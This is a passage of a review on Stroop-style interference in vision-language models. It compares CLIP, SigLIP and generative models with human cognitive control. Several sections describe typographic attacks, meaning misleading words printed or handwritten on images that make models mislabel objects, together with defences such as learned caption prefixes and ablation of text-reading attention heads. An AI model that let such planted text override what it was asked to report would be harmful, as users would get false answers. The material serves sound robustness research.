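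A learned caption can protect CLIP from misleading text better than a handwritten one. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, trained a single artificial word to go before the category name in each caption, without changing CLIP itself. On real photographs of objects with misleading labels attached, accuracy rose from 46.8 to 64.5 per cent, while on ten ordinary image collections it fell by less than one percentage point. Lemesle's handwritten captions reduced the influence of printed words by at most 11 points.

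This differs from a human task set, the state of readiness that an instruction produces. The instruction in Cohen's network raises the ink's strength above 1 before the comparison, while a caption changes only the weights in this sum. If CLIP's image encoder dropped the ink, no caption could recover it. Changes to the picture do alter the strengths, which is why fading the letters had such a large effect.

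Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Visual Representations*, tested whether a text description changes how well models find scenes that contain a particular small object, such as a fruit bowl in a kitchen. They searched with image embeddings and supplied a description of the object. Describing the wrong object made no difference to the results from CLIP and SigLIP. Their own model, which feeds the description into the layers of the image encoder, found the right scene 96 per cent of the time, and its accuracy fell by 48 percentage points when the description was wrong. They contrast ordinary encoders with human vision, where reading something beforehand can change how a person sees a picture.

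Hsieh and colleagues made a similar change to CLIP by adding the instruction as an extra input to its image encoder. This raised the colour score in the shape experiment from 57 to 87 and slightly improved the shape score. Many newer embedding models are designed this way. *Think Then Embed* (2025) describes models that combine an image, text and a task instruction into one embedding. Such a model could embed GREEN in red ink differently depending on whether the instruction mentions the word or the ink, though the paper does not test this on Stroop images. *See the Answer, Learn to Embed* (2026) cautions that the usual training shows which candidate is right but not which parts of the input make it right. The claim that the embedding is fixed before the question is asked therefore applies to CLIP and SigLIP, but not to every contrastively trained model.

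### Task bias in ordinary photographs

The idea that CLIP settles on a task by itself goes back to Menon, Chandratreya and Vondrick's *Task Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2022). They collected photographs with several correct answers, such as the main object, the action and the visible text. For each photograph, they compared two correct answers and recorded which was closer to CLIP's image embedding. On most photographs one answer was much closer, but which one was hard to predict. Sometimes it was a small piece of text in a large scene, and sometimes a minor object rather than an obvious action. They regarded the typographic attack as a special case of this task bias.

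Over the whole collection of photographs, CLIP had no general preference for text, choosing the object in 50.3 per cent and the text in 49.7 per cent. In the Stroop test, it chose the word 87 times out of 90. The ten realistic images that Teker and colleagues generated split five to five. CLIP favoured the written word for an exit sign and a speed limit, for example, but the colour or symbol for a green sign reading STOP and a crossed-out Wi-Fi icon labelled CONNECTED. These images are hardly a representative sample, and a red exit sign presents little conflict, but together with the photographs they suggest that the word's dominance is strongest in images that contain little else.

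Menon and colleagues also tried captions that named the task, such as one stating that the image shows text that reads a certain way, with erratic results. When the choice was between an object and an action, task-specific captions reduced the share of object answers by 37.5 per cent. They concluded that CLIP's image representation already determines which task the model performs. This is right about the embedding, which the captions cannot alter, but too strong about the answers, because the captions changed many of them, though not reliably in the intended direction.

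To solve this, they gave the image encoder the task along with the picture, in the form of a small set of extra inputs trained for each task. With these inputs, the embedding was closer to the answer for the intended task at least 99 per cent of the time on each of the three tasks they compared. The inputs work somewhat like a human task set, although each task needs its own training, whereas a person needs only to hear the instruction.

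### Six generative models and an ambiguous question

According to Ruthardt and colleagues, most generative models also encode the image without using the question, but the language model then processes the image features together with the question. In principle, it can pick out the ink color when the question is about ink color.

Teker and colleagues showed their 100 images to six open models and asked, "What color is the word in this image?" They sorted the replies into those that named only the ink, only the word, both or neither. On incongruent images, Kosmos-2 never named the ink. InstructBLIP named only the ink 28.9 per cent of the time. LLaVA did so 54.4 per cent of the time and was the only model to name the ink more often than the word. GIT's replies were mixed, and 18.9 per cent named neither. BLIP-2 named both 31.1 per cent of the time, in sentences such as "The word BLUE is written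 in red".

The scoring of these replies is inconsistent. The team calls the question intentionally underspecified, since it could refer to the ink or to the colour that the word names, but then treats the ink as the correct answer because the instruction explicitly asks for it. If the question is ambiguous, a model that replies with the word may have understood it differently and suffered no interference, whereas Stroop's students knew exactly what they had to name. BLIP-2's replies raise a further difficulty, since a sentence that correctly reports both the word and the ink is a better description than either alone, and a person in a Stroop experiment has no opportunity to give one.

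The tests with clearer questions are better evidence. Qwen2-VL, an Alibaba model with about 7 billion parameters, named the ink on 31.1 per cent of incongruent images when told to ignore the written word and answer only with the ink colour. A shorter question that asked only for the ink colour raised this to 60.0 per cent. A further test used nine wordings, the first of which was the shorter question.

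| Core of the question to Qwen2-VL | Ink named (%) |
|---|---|
| colour of the letters in this picture | 97 |
| only the colour of the ink used in the image | 88 |
| only the ink colour shown, with no other description | 83 |
| ink colour of the text in the image | 58 |
| ink colour of the printed word | 48 |
| colour of the ink, not the written word | 45 |
| ink colour of the letters | 37 |
| read the image and give only the ink colour | 31 |
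| "Ink color only" | 24 |

These percentages are all whole numbers, so they probably cover all 100 images, including the ten congruent ones. If the model got those ten right, it named the ink colour on between 14 and 87 of the 90 incongruent images, or 16 to 97 per cent.

Teker and colleagues suggest that telling the model to ignore the word may draw its attention to it. Results from the nine wordings give this little support. Three of the wordings that scored below 40 per cent do not mention the written word, and the one that explicitly rules it out scored in the middle. They also suggest that specific questions work best, but "ink colour of the letters" is as specific as "colour of the letters in this picture" and scored 60 points lower. The model may respond to small differences in phrasing for reasons unrelated to how clearly the phrasing defines the task. Whatever the reason, a result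 from a single wording is very weak evidence of how strongly text interferes with colour in a model like this.

The appendix also contains figures that match none of these wordings. In one passage, Qwen2-VL follows the word on 97 per cent of images and the ink on 13 per cent, but the passage does not identify the question. The same passage gives LLaVA 12 per cent for the ink, against 54.4 per cent in the main test, perhaps because the passage refers to version 1.5 and the main test used version 1.6.

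Teker and colleagues conclude that larger models with more training on instructions suffer less from the conflict. They describe Qwen2-VL as the largest of the six, but their own list puts BLIP-2 at about 13 billion parameters. The percentages they report for Qwen2-VL also come from clearer questions than the one they asked the other five. Testing the effect of size would require asking several models from the same family the same unambiguous question. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Stroop and other conflict tasks to 47 models in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*.

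## How contrastive models come to read: captions and attention heads

Teker and colleagues measured how far a written word moves CLIP's embedding, but not how written words came to have such a large effect. People learn to read automatically through practice, and then read words without intending to. CLIP's training captions could serve as the practice, and its involuntary reading could come from whatever part of the image encoder picks up lettering regardless of the user's question.

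### Captions that repeat the lettering

CLIP is trained only to match images with captions, but reading the text in an image is sometimes the easiest way to do this. If a book cover's caption is the book's title, an encoder that recognises the letters can find the match without recognising anything else in the picture.

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, measured how often captions in LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion web images, repeat text from their images. They ran a text-recognition program over the images and compared the words it found with the captions. Nearly 55 per cent of the images contained text. In 61 per cent of those, or a third of the whole collection, the caption repeated at least one of the words exactly. Their introduction gives a figure above 90 per cent, which their own counts contradict. Across all captions,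 15 per cent of the words also appeared in the image. Counting near-matches raises the share to 30 per cent, since the program sometimes misspells words.

LAION-2B was filtered with OpenAI's CLIP, which could already read, and includes only image-caption pairs that CLIP gave a similarity of at least 0.28. When Lin and colleagues painted over the lettering in images with text, the average similarity between those images and their captions fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over areas where other images had text lowered it only to 0.326. The filter therefore favours pairs whose captions repeat the lettering. CC12M, a smaller collection assembled by a rule-based system without CLIP, had text in 37 per cent of its images, and 6 per cent of its caption words matched that text exactly. Captions evidently repeat lettering even without CLIP filtering, but less often than in LAION-2B. OpenAI trained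 its own CLIP on a different collection, so the LAION-2B figures only suggest how that model learned to read.

Lin's group trained small CLIP models from scratch on selected parts of LAION-2B to test whether such captions teach a model to read. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet photographs that each model with a transformer image encoder labelled correctly.

| Training pairs | Selection | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
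|---|---|---|
| 12 million | random | 31.4 |
| 12 million | no text in any image | 37.0 |
| 12 million | text in every image | 12.9 |
| 3 million | random | 13.1 |
| 3 million | text in every image, none of it in the caption | 13.2 |
| 3 million | at least 30% of the caption's words in the image | 2.9 |
| 3 million | all of the caption's words in the image | 1.3 |

In the fifth row, lettering in the images did no harm as long as the captions ignored it, but captions that repeated the lettering nearly wiped out the model's ability to recognise objects. Those captions did teach the models to read, and models trained only on images with text were the best at matching a plain image of a single word to that word. Raising the share of repeated words did not always improve reading, perhaps because captions that consist mostly of repeated words are short.

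The group found the same trade-off in BLIP, a model that can also answer questions about images. BLIP correctly answered 13.7 per cent of questions that required reading after training on images without text, and 19.1 per cent after training only on images with text. On ordinary questions, the version trained on images without text was more accurate, at 71.2 per cent compared with 68.9.

Finally, they trained a model on 107 million pairs after removing every image with detected text. The average similarity between a picture of a word and the word itself was 0.163 for this model, 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for OpenCLIP, an open-source version trained on LAION-2B. The filtered model's ImageNet accuracy was 52.6 per cent, about 11 points below CLIP's, but it was trained on about a quarter as many pairs. Its similarity score may partly reflect some ability to read, since the detector misses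 some text.

CLIP and OpenCLIP both gave slightly higher similarities to rare words than to common ones, although common words must have appeared far more often in their training data. This does not fit a simple practice account, but word length may explain it, because rare words tend to be longer and both models did better on longer words.

### One architecture, ten collections

Lin's experiments connect captions to reading, but they did not test whether the models that read best are also the easiest to mislead. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SCAM*. They photographed 1,162 scenes in which an everyday object stands next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, and each model chose between the object's name and the word on the note. Almost all models chose the object's name nearly every time when the writing was covered, but the accuracy of the 99 contrastive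 models fell by 26 points on average when it was visible.

The group compared models with the same architecture that differed only in their training data. The table shows seven of the ten collections.

| Training collection | Object named despite the note (%) |
|---|---|
| CommonPool, filtered by caption overlap with ImageNet class names | 91.8 |
| CommonPool, filtered by image overlap with ImageNet | 91.0 |
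| CommonPool, unfiltered | 88.7 |
| CommonPool, filtered by CLIP similarity | 71.2 |
| LAION-2B | 69.2 |
| LAION-400M | 69.0 |
| DataComp, largest version | 68.4 |

The third and fourth rows come from the same pool of web pairs. Selecting pairs by the similarity scores of an OpenAI CLIP model lowered accuracy by 17.5 points. That CLIP model named the object only 40 per cent of the time, and it seems to have passed on this weakness through the pairs it selected. Lin's measurements suggest a plausible mechanism, because CLIP scores a pair higher when the caption repeats the lettering in the image. But filtering also changes the size and quality of a collection, and Westerhoff and colleagues did not count repeated words in any of the collections.

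A model can also read words well without usually being misled by them. In Lin's comparison, a model trained on a large unfiltered pool, apparently the one in the third row, scored 0.338 on pictures of single words, higher than OpenAI's CLIP. If the pools are the same, this training produces a model that matches isolated words well and still usually names the object when the word and the object conflict.

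Architecture matters less than data. In an earlier version of the study, *SCAM* (2025), OpenAI's transformer models resisted the notes better than its convolutional ones, scoring 43.6 per cent against 35.8. SigLIP models scored 75.8 per cent, against 69.0 for CLIP models trained on the same collection. That advantage may not extend to colour words, where SigLIP 2 named the ink even less often than CLIP did. Transformers that cut the image into smaller patches tended to be easier to mislead, perhaps because finer patches make handwriting more legible. Larger notes misled the models more, but the number of parameters made no visible difference.

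In generative models, the size of the attached language model seems to matter. Three versions of LLaVA share one OpenAI image encoder, which named the object only 33.9 per cent of the time when used alone. LLaVA scored about 58 per cent with language models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, and 84.9 per cent with one of 34 billion. The encoder's output must therefore contain information about the object, even though comparing that output with captions usually favours the word. Size doesn't explain everything, because Llama 3.2 with 90 billion parameters scored only 71.0 per cent, and the 12-billion version of Gemma 3 did worse than the 4-billion one.

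### Practice in people and in models

These results agree with MacLeod and Dunbar's experiment and with Cohen's network, in which the amount of practice largely determined which process dominated. In vision-language models, the training captions provide the practice.

MacLeod and Dunbar, though, tested the same people before and after they practised the shape names, while Lin's group trained each model from scratch on a fixed collection and so compared separate models with different training. People also keep learning, as Stroop's students did when their reading recovered after the colour practice, but a released CLIP model doesn't change unless someone trains it further.

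Reading and seeing also compete during a model's training, because the model learns little about objects when it can match an image to its caption by reading text in the image. This competition has no obvious parallel in MacLeod and Dunbar's experiment, where practice at naming shapes did not replace people's experience of colours.

### Finding the heads that read

The second mark of automaticity concerns what happens inside the encoder when text appears. Arias and colleagues only counted word-selective neurons. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe and colleagues looked for parts of the encoder that carry information about written words and then interfered with them.

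They worked with five sizes of OpenCLIP whose image encoders are transformers. These encoders cut an image into patches and represent each patch as a token. An extra token, the class token, collects information from the patches layer by layer and finally becomes the image embedding. Several attention heads in each layer do this collecting. Each head assigns the tokens weights that sum to 1 and adds the weighted mixture of their contents to the class token.

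Hufe's group first printed a wrong class name on photographs from a hundred ImageNet categories. At every layer, they trained two simple classifiers on the class token, one to predict the object and the other to predict the printed word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually through the network. Accuracy for the word stayed low in the early layers, climbed steeply in the second half and exceeded 99 per cent at the end. The gains came after the attention steps, while the processing steps between them tended to lose information, so the group searched only the attention heads.

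They then gave each head a typographic attention score. They added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and calculated how much of the head's attention to the patches fell on the text:

$$T = \sum_{x} \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_t(x)}{\sum_{t} A_t(x)},$$

where $A_t(x)$ is the weight that the class token gives to patch $t$ of image $x$. Suppose a head gives 0.2 to the class token itself, 0.6 to the text patches and 0.2 to the rest of the picture. Its share for that image is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. In the smallest model, only a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average. All of them were in the second half of the network, and the word classifier improved sharply only after the layers that contained them.

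A head that attends to text does not necessarily cause the wrong label. To test whether the selected heads did, the group set the weight they gave to the class token and rescaled the patch weights to fill the remainder. If the head in the example gives 0.9 to the class token, the text patches receive 0.075 instead of 0.6. Raising the class token's weight reduced the printed word's influence on the label, and lowering it had the opposite effect. The results in both directions are good evidence that these heads pass on information about the word.

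The highest-scoring head in the smallest model also put more weight on the image patches when a photograph contained a printed word. The ordinary photographs that drew a similar response contained incidental lettering such as watermarks. This is about as close as CLIP comes to involuntary reading, since the lettering triggers the head whether or not it is related to the labels. The claim is stronger for people, because they can read a word despite intending not to.

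### What happens when the heads are off

Hufe and colleagues chose which heads to ablate (switch off) by going down the ranking one at a time. They kept a head off if this improved accuracy on the photographs with printed words, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by a full percentage point. An ablated head adds nothing to the class token, while the patch tokens stay as they were. The last column of the table shows how often the model picked the right word from a short list when given an image of text.

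| Model | Heads off | Object named, printed photographs (%) | Same, text blurred instead (%) | Object named, ordinary photographs (%) | Words read (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 8 of 144 | 46.9 → 66.8 | 68.5 | 74.4 → 75.0 | 55.5 → 25.0 |
| L | 29 of 288 | 51.9 → 72.2 | 75.1 | 79.8 → 79.5 | 65.8 → 35.5 |
| H | 24 of 384 | 54.1 → 75.3 | 80.0 | 83.7 → 83.4 | 63.5 → 51.3 |
| G | 29 of 480 | 46.7 → 68.8 | 79.6 | 83.2 → 82.6 | 65.1 → 51.4 |
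| Big-G | 26 of 576 | 61.9 → 78.6 | 80.8 | 85.1 → 84.7 | 74.8 → 54.5 |

Switching off 4.5 to 10.1 per cent of the heads raised accuracy on photographs with words printed on them by 17 to 22 points. Accuracy on ordinary photographs changed by less than one point. The gains also held for real photographs of objects with handwritten notes, which the group had not used to choose the heads.

The blurring column shows results for an alternative defence, in which a program finds the text and blurs it before CLIP processes the picture. Ablation achieved between 67 and 92 per cent of the improvement that blurring did, depending on the model, so part of the word's influence probably reaches the embedding by other routes. The reading test also suggests this, because no model stopped reading altogether after ablation. The smallest lost more than half of its reading accuracy, and the three largest lost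 between about a fifth and a quarter.

### A second search, and a different set of heads

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, looked for reading heads without using any labels. Where a head looks is only half of what it does, since it also selects what to copy from each patch. Their method takes both into account. It draws random directions in the space of a head's output and calculates, for each direction, which patches contribute to it:

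$$g_j = A_j\,(V_j - F), \qquad F = \sum_k A_k V_k.$$

Here $A_j$ is the attention to patch $j$, $V_j$ is how strongly the patch's content points in the chosen direction, and $F$ is the total that the head collects. A patch gets a high value if the head attends to it and it carries more of the direction than the head's average. Suppose a head attends to one text patch and two other patches with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their $V_j$ are 4, 1 and 3. Then $F$ is 2.9, and the patches get values of 0.55, −0.57 and 0.02. The method ignores negative values, so the text patch accounts for nearly all of the result. A head counts as a reading head if its average share for text is unusually high for its layer.

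The search needed 1,280 photographs with added text and took less than a minute per model. Liu and colleagues then made the class token in the selected heads attend only to itself. In the model of size H, accuracy on a set of a thousand typographic attacks rose from 53.4 to 76.2 per cent, and the share of answers that named the misleading word fell from 42.0 to 14.4 per cent. Averaged over five models and four sets of attacks, their method was 6.1 points more accurate than Hufe's when both had the same small amount of data. For size L, however, Hufe's published results were better on two of the three sets they share. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 0.2 to 0.9 points.

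Both groups found small sets of heads that matter, but not quite the same ones. Liu's group searched only the last fifth of the layers. In the smallest model, which has 12 layers, the head that Hufe's method scored highest is in layer 6, outside that range, yet the two methods protected this model about equally well. Reading in CLIP therefore seems to depend on several heads at different depths, and it can be blocked at more than one point. It can fairly be called "localised" to a small fraction of the network, but not to a single site.

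The result also carries over poorly to generative models. Liu's group switched off reading heads in the image encoders of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3, this time for all the patch tokens, because these models pass the patches on to the language model. Accuracy on questions about images with misleading text rose by 0.01 to 1.7 points. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) reports that, in four generative models, the heads that read text can also put into words what other parts of an image show. A head that helps with reading may therefore help turn images into language more generally, which would make it harder to remove reading alone.

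### Ignoring a word and losing the ability to read it

Stroop interference in people can be weakened without making them worse readers, for example by colouring only one letter of the word. Ablation instead reduces interference in CLIP by damaging the reading ability that causes it, as the last column of the table shows. Hufe and colleagues therefore recommend their models only where misleading text is a greater danger than an inability to read.

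Azuma and Matsui's trained caption word is closer to what people do, because a user can leave it out when the task is to read. In Hufe's comparison on the size-L model, the word raised accuracy on one set of attacks from 50.6 to 82.8 per cent, while ablation reached only 60.6, but ablation did better on the other two sets. The adjustable weight on the class token could in principle be used in a similar way, set high for questions about the object and low for questions about the text. It would then resemble the instruction units in Cohen's network, though someone outside the model would still have to choose the setting.

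Neither group tested its altered models on colour words, and the result is hard to predict. CLIP could usually name the ink colour of scrambled nonwords, which suggests that a model unable to read RED should do well at naming its ink colour. But the ink and the word occupy the same patches in a Stroop image, unlike the object and the word in the typographic attacks. A head that no longer collects information from the lettering may therefore lose the colour as well as the word.

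## Conflict tasks given to many generative models

Generative models, unlike CLIP, can be given Stroop's instruction. Teker and colleagues tested a handful of them and suggested that larger ones do better when word and ink conflict. In *Machine Psychophysics*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 108 models. The open-source ones ranged from 1 billion to 110 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They interpret their results as evidence of cognitive control, the ability to stick to a goal when something else prompts a different response.

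### Three tasks with two possible answers

The Stroop task had 42 congruent and 42 incongruent images in seven colours, and the model had to name the ink colour. Two flanker tasks, each with 90 congruent and 90 incongruent images, required it to identify the middle letter or digit of a row and ignore its neighbours. Every question offered two answers, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. A model that scores far below that is presumably choosing the answer that the distractor suggests.

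Accuracy was lower on incongruent images in all three tasks. Luo and colleagues report t statistics (the average difference divided by its standard error) of 17.9 for letters, 16.9 for digits and 9.0 for the Stroop task. If these come from paired scores for 108 models, dividing by the square root of 108 gives average differences of 1.7, 1.6 and 0.9 standard deviations. These values measure how consistent the drop in accuracy is across models, rather than its size in percentage points.

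The team also ran 238 control trials to check that the models could read words, recognise colours and locate items when nothing conflicted. Some used a neutral word of similar length in place of a colour word, such as CAR for RED. The models got 85 per cent of the control trials right, which Luo and colleagues describe as at or near ceiling, though this still means about one error in seven without any conflict. The figure pools colour, word, position and flanker trials, so it can't serve as a baseline for naming ink colour.

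### The squared tasks, and a shortcut that would explain them

Four fifths of the benchmark's 2,220 trials use harder "squared" versions of the tasks, which Burgoyne and colleagues introduced in 2023. In the squared Stroop task, the model must choose which of two coloured words names the ink colour of a target word. If the target is RED in blue ink, the right option is the word BLUE, whatever its ink colour. In the squared flanker task, the right option is the one whose middle character matches the target's outer characters.

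No model came close to a perfect score on both the fully congruent and the fully incongruent items. The largest models did fairly well on the congruent items but scored below 50 per cent on the incongruent ones. Smaller models mostly guessed. Even OpenAI's GPT-4o, which resolved the standard conflicts, remained vulnerable to interference in the squared tasks.

A model would produce this pattern if it took a simple shortcut and picked whichever option most resembled the target, judging by the word in the Stroop task and by the whole row in the flanker task. The table shows what such a model would choose for displays with two colours or two letters.

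| Target / options | Stroop target | Right option; wrong option | Shortcut | Flanker target | Right option; wrong option | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| congruent / congruent | RED in red | RED in red; BLUE in blue | right | AAAAA | AAAAA; BBBBB | right |
| congruent / incongruent | RED in red | RED in blue; BLUE in red | right | AAAAA | BBABB; AABAA | wrong |
| incongruent / congruent | RED in blue | BLUE in blue; RED in red | wrong | AABAA | AAAAA; BBBBB | right |
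| incongruent / incongruent | RED in blue | BLUE in red; RED in blue | wrong | AABAA | BBABB; AABAA | wrong |

In the last row, the wrong option is identical to the target. The two middle rows are more informative, because the shortcut would produce opposite results in the two tasks. Luo and colleagues found this reversal. The models did much better with incongruent targets and congruent options than with the opposite arrangement in the flanker tasks, but worse in the Stroop task. In the letter flanker task, they also scored about equally in the two conditions where the shortcut always fails. Average scores cannot prove that any model uses the shortcut, but the shortcut would explain the pattern without any control mechanism.

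### Model size as a substitute for thinking time

Luo and colleagues compare their models with people in forced-response experiments, in which participants must answer at a set moment and the experimenter varies how long before that moment the stimulus appears. They report that people perform at chance when they have less than about 200 milliseconds. Between 200 and 400 milliseconds, the distractor dominates responses and accuracy on incongruent items drops. After that, people resolve the conflict. This dip in human accuracy is well established. Poth and Krause (2025) point out in *The forced-response method* that earlier researchers had used the same approach under other names and found distraction in the same time window. Stins, Polderman and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional accuracy in response interference tasks*, found below-chance flanker performance in responses faster than 400 milliseconds.

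The usual tools for testing models don't let researchers set a model's processing time, so Luo and colleagues use the number of parameters instead.

| Models | Standard, congruent | Standard, incongruent | Squared, fully congruent | Squared, fully incongruent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smallest (about 1–3 billion) | near ceiling | near floor | chance | chance |
| middle (about 3–30 billion) | near ceiling | below chance | mostly chance | mostly chance |
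| largest (about 100 billion) | ceiling | ceiling | fairly high | below chance |

On this reading, a large model resembles a hurried person on a squared task and a person with time to spare on a standard task. The best evidence for this is in the bottom right cell, where larger models score below models that guess on fully incongruent items. If larger models were simply better at everything, their scores on these items should rise with size.

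The shortcut weakens this argument, because a model that has learnt to compare words but can't yet apply the rule would also fall below chance. The smallest models are another difficulty, because on the standard tasks they almost always got congruent items right and incongruent ones wrong, while people with very little time are at chance on both. Luo and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and attribute it to a strong bias towards one kind of information, giving colour recognition as an example. But a bias towards colour would help a model name the ink, so explaining the Stroop failures would require a bias towards reading.

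The comparison also uses different models. A 100-billion-parameter model usually differs from a 3-billion one in training data and tuning as well as size, whereas the human curve shows the same people given more or less time. A model's parameter count is also the same for easy and hard images, while people spend longer on the hard ones. A more direct test would vary the number of reasoning steps one model is allowed before it answers and check whether its accuracy dips and recovers.

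### What the 2026 revision changed

In a short conference version, Luo and colleagues wrote that a limited form of human-like executive function may have emerged. The full 2025 paper made the claim stronger by leaving out "limited". In February 2026 the team revised the paper into the 47-model study mentioned earlier, with 4,410 tasks in seven paradigms. The new tasks use more everyday images. Some are photographs with a misleading word or sentence added. For others, an image generator made a picture of an object and versions that differ only in the text on it. Still others show an elated person with the label "miserable", or a dolphin in the mountains.

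The revision's breakdown by task gives these average accuracies. Differences come from unrounded scores.

| Task | Congruent (%) | Incongruent (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop, question about the word | 95.3 | 93.8 | 1.5 |
| Stroop, question about the ink | 96.8 | 93.1 | 3.7 |
| Flanker, letters | 87.3 | 86.0 | 1.3 |
| Flanker, digits | 85.9 | 82.4 | 3.5 |
| Word over a photograph | 97.7 | 81.3 | 16.4 |
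| Scene against common knowledge | 95.1 | 69.4 | 25.8 |
| Label against a visible property | 97.1 | 56.2 | 40.9 |
| Squared Stroop | 59.1 | 36.6 | 22.5 |

On these figures, the classic Stroop effect has almost disappeared. Neither the 3.7-point drop for naming the ink nor the smaller drop for reading the word is statistically reliable. In the 2025 version, most models scored below chance on incongruent items in the standard tasks. Differences in the models, images or questions could explain part of the change.

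The revision's figures are also inconsistent. It gives an overall congruency effect of 28.5 points for the standard tasks, a drop from 85.2 to 56.7 per cent. But every task in the breakdown has a congruent score above 85.2, so 85.2 cannot be their average. The overall comparison's t statistic of 13.98 and p-value of 3.6 × 10⁻²⁵ imply about 100 pairs of scores, twice the number of models. The overall figure may come from the earlier, larger set. Another passage lists the flanker effects among the largest, at above 40 points, but in the breakdown they are 1 to 4 points. These contradictions leave the size of the standard Stroop effect across generative models uncertain.

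Unlike the 2025 version, the revision asks about both parts of the same image. With words over objects, the models correctly answered 82.0 per cent of the questions about the text and 72.1 per cent of those about the object. On coloured words, 37 of 43 models had scores on the two questions within 5 points of each other. These scores measure how well models do each task, whereas the human asymmetry concerns how much each feature interferes with the other. The nearest equivalent is the pair of Stroop differences in the table, 3.7 and 1.5 points, which are in the human direction but too small to rely on.

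### Size in a text-only Stroop task

Results from another set of models partly support the size argument. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open-weight language models 13 written psychological tasks, including a Stroop task in which a colour label replaced the ink. The models' average accuracy fell from 92.6 per cent on congruent items to 55.5 per cent on incongruent ones. In published data from people doing the ordinary task, it fell from 97.6 to 92.5 per cent. The models answered with the word instead of the colour on 37.6 per cent of incongruent items, and people did so on 4.2 per cent.

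Conflict raised the error rate 32 percentage points more in the models than in people. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the difference was only 4.3 points, with an interval from −3.1 to 14.2. But when Hou and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 54 models, they found no reliable relation between size and interference. Nine models is also a small sample, and nobody tested people on the written version.

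The flanker results in CogBattery differ from those of the 2025 benchmark, where the models showed flanker interference more consistently than Stroop interference. In CogBattery, the Stroop excess appeared in every model family, while the flanker excess was estimated at 6.5 points and its true value could be zero. Larger models do not seem to gain one general capacity that shows up equally in every conflict task.

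### Two coloured words in one image

Conflict adaptation requires a sequence of trials, but a model normally answers each question independently. Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, therefore put two coloured words in one image, side by side or one above the other. The model had to name both ink colours in order, so the first word served as the previous trial and the second as the current one. Hu told the model not to read the words and to answer in exactly two words.

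The images used six colours, and the two words in an image never shared one, either as ink or as a written name. For each layout, this gives 30 images with two congruent words, 120 with a congruent word followed by an incongruent one, 120 with the opposite order and 360 with two incongruent words. Hu tested 13 open models and compared the log probabilities they gave to the correct second colour. This measure can show a difference even when a model answers nearly everything correctly.

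In 12 of the 13 models, the correct ink color of an incongruent second word received a higher average value when the first word was also incongruent. The exception, Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters, answered every item correctly, and Hu suspects a ceiling effect, meaning that the task left no room for improvement. But the 32-billion-parameter version also answered every item correctly and still followed the usual pattern, so a ceiling effect may not be the whole explanation.

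Hu's comparison covers only part of what psychologists mean by conflict adaptation, which is a smaller congruency effect after conflict. Measuring that effect also requires congruent second words. If an incongruent first word made the model equally better at every second word, Hu's comparison would be positive even though the congruency effect had not changed. The two measures gave different results in the first experiment of *Conflict adaptation in a confound-minimized face-word Stroop task* (Caisachana Guevara, Huber and colleagues, 2026), where people responded faster to incongruent items after conflict but the congruency effect did not shrink reliably.

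### Control, or copying the first answer?

When a person names the ink of a second word, the first word is no longer on the screen, but a model producing its second answer still has the whole image and its own first answer in its input. If the image shows RED in blue ink and then GREEN in yellow ink, the first answer, "blue", can only be an ink colour, so it gives the model an example of the task done correctly. If the first word is RED in red ink, the answer "red" fits reading and ink naming equally well.

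Language models readily continue patterns in their input, which alone could improve the second answer after an incongruent word. Hu acknowledges a related possibility, that conflict may help a model understand what the task demands. The results for InternVL 3.5 4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, fit this explanation well. Its error rate on incongruent second words was 17.5 per cent after a congruent first word and 2.5 per cent after an incongruent one. A drop this large after one item looks more like the model correcting a misunderstanding of the task than a small increase in attention, though it does not prove it.

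An experimenter could distinguish the explanations by changing the first answer before the model gives the second, though Hu did not run this test. For the word RED in blue ink, the inserted answer would be "red". If the model copies the pattern, it should tend to read the second word too. If the conflict in the image triggers control, the second answer should still benefit, because the image is the same.

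### Features for words, inks and conflict

Hu also looked for the source of the behaviour inside InternVL 3.5 4B, using a variant of the sparse autoencoder called a transcoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild the activity in a model's layer from a few active units out of a very large set. Because few are active at once, each unit, or feature, tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a colour. Other researchers had made the transcoder for Qwen 3 4B, the language model on which InternVL is built. Hu acknowledges that the fit is imperfect because InternVL's own training changed that language model's weights.

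Hu found features for red ink by subtracting the average activity for images without any red from the average for images whose first word was in red ink. Hu used the same method to find text features for the written word RED, then grouped features that became active together into "supernodes."

Ink and text each have one group of features in the early layers and one in the late layers, and the groups partly overlap. The early text group spans layers 3 to 15, the early ink group spans layers 8 to 11, and both late groups span layers 19 to 33. Text has more features in the early layers and ink has more in the late ones. Hu compares this to people reading words more automatically than they name colours.

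The early layers fit that comparison, since text features appear sooner and in greater number. But the number of features doesn't measure their influence on the answer, and the same problem applies to the neuron counts of Arias and colleagues in CLIP. In the late layers, ink features outnumber text features, but this may be because the instruction asks the model to name an ink colour. Hu presents this analysis only for red.

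To find features related to conflict, Hu subtracted the activity for a congruent word followed by an incongruent one from the activity for two incongruent words. This identified a group of features in layers 24 and 25 that were active in many contexts and had no clear meaning of their own. Hu then ablated these features by setting them to zero.

| First word | Errors on an incongruent second word, intact (%) | Same, after ablation (%) |
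|---|---|---|
| congruent | 17.5 | 59.2 |
| incongruent | 2.5 | 20.8 |

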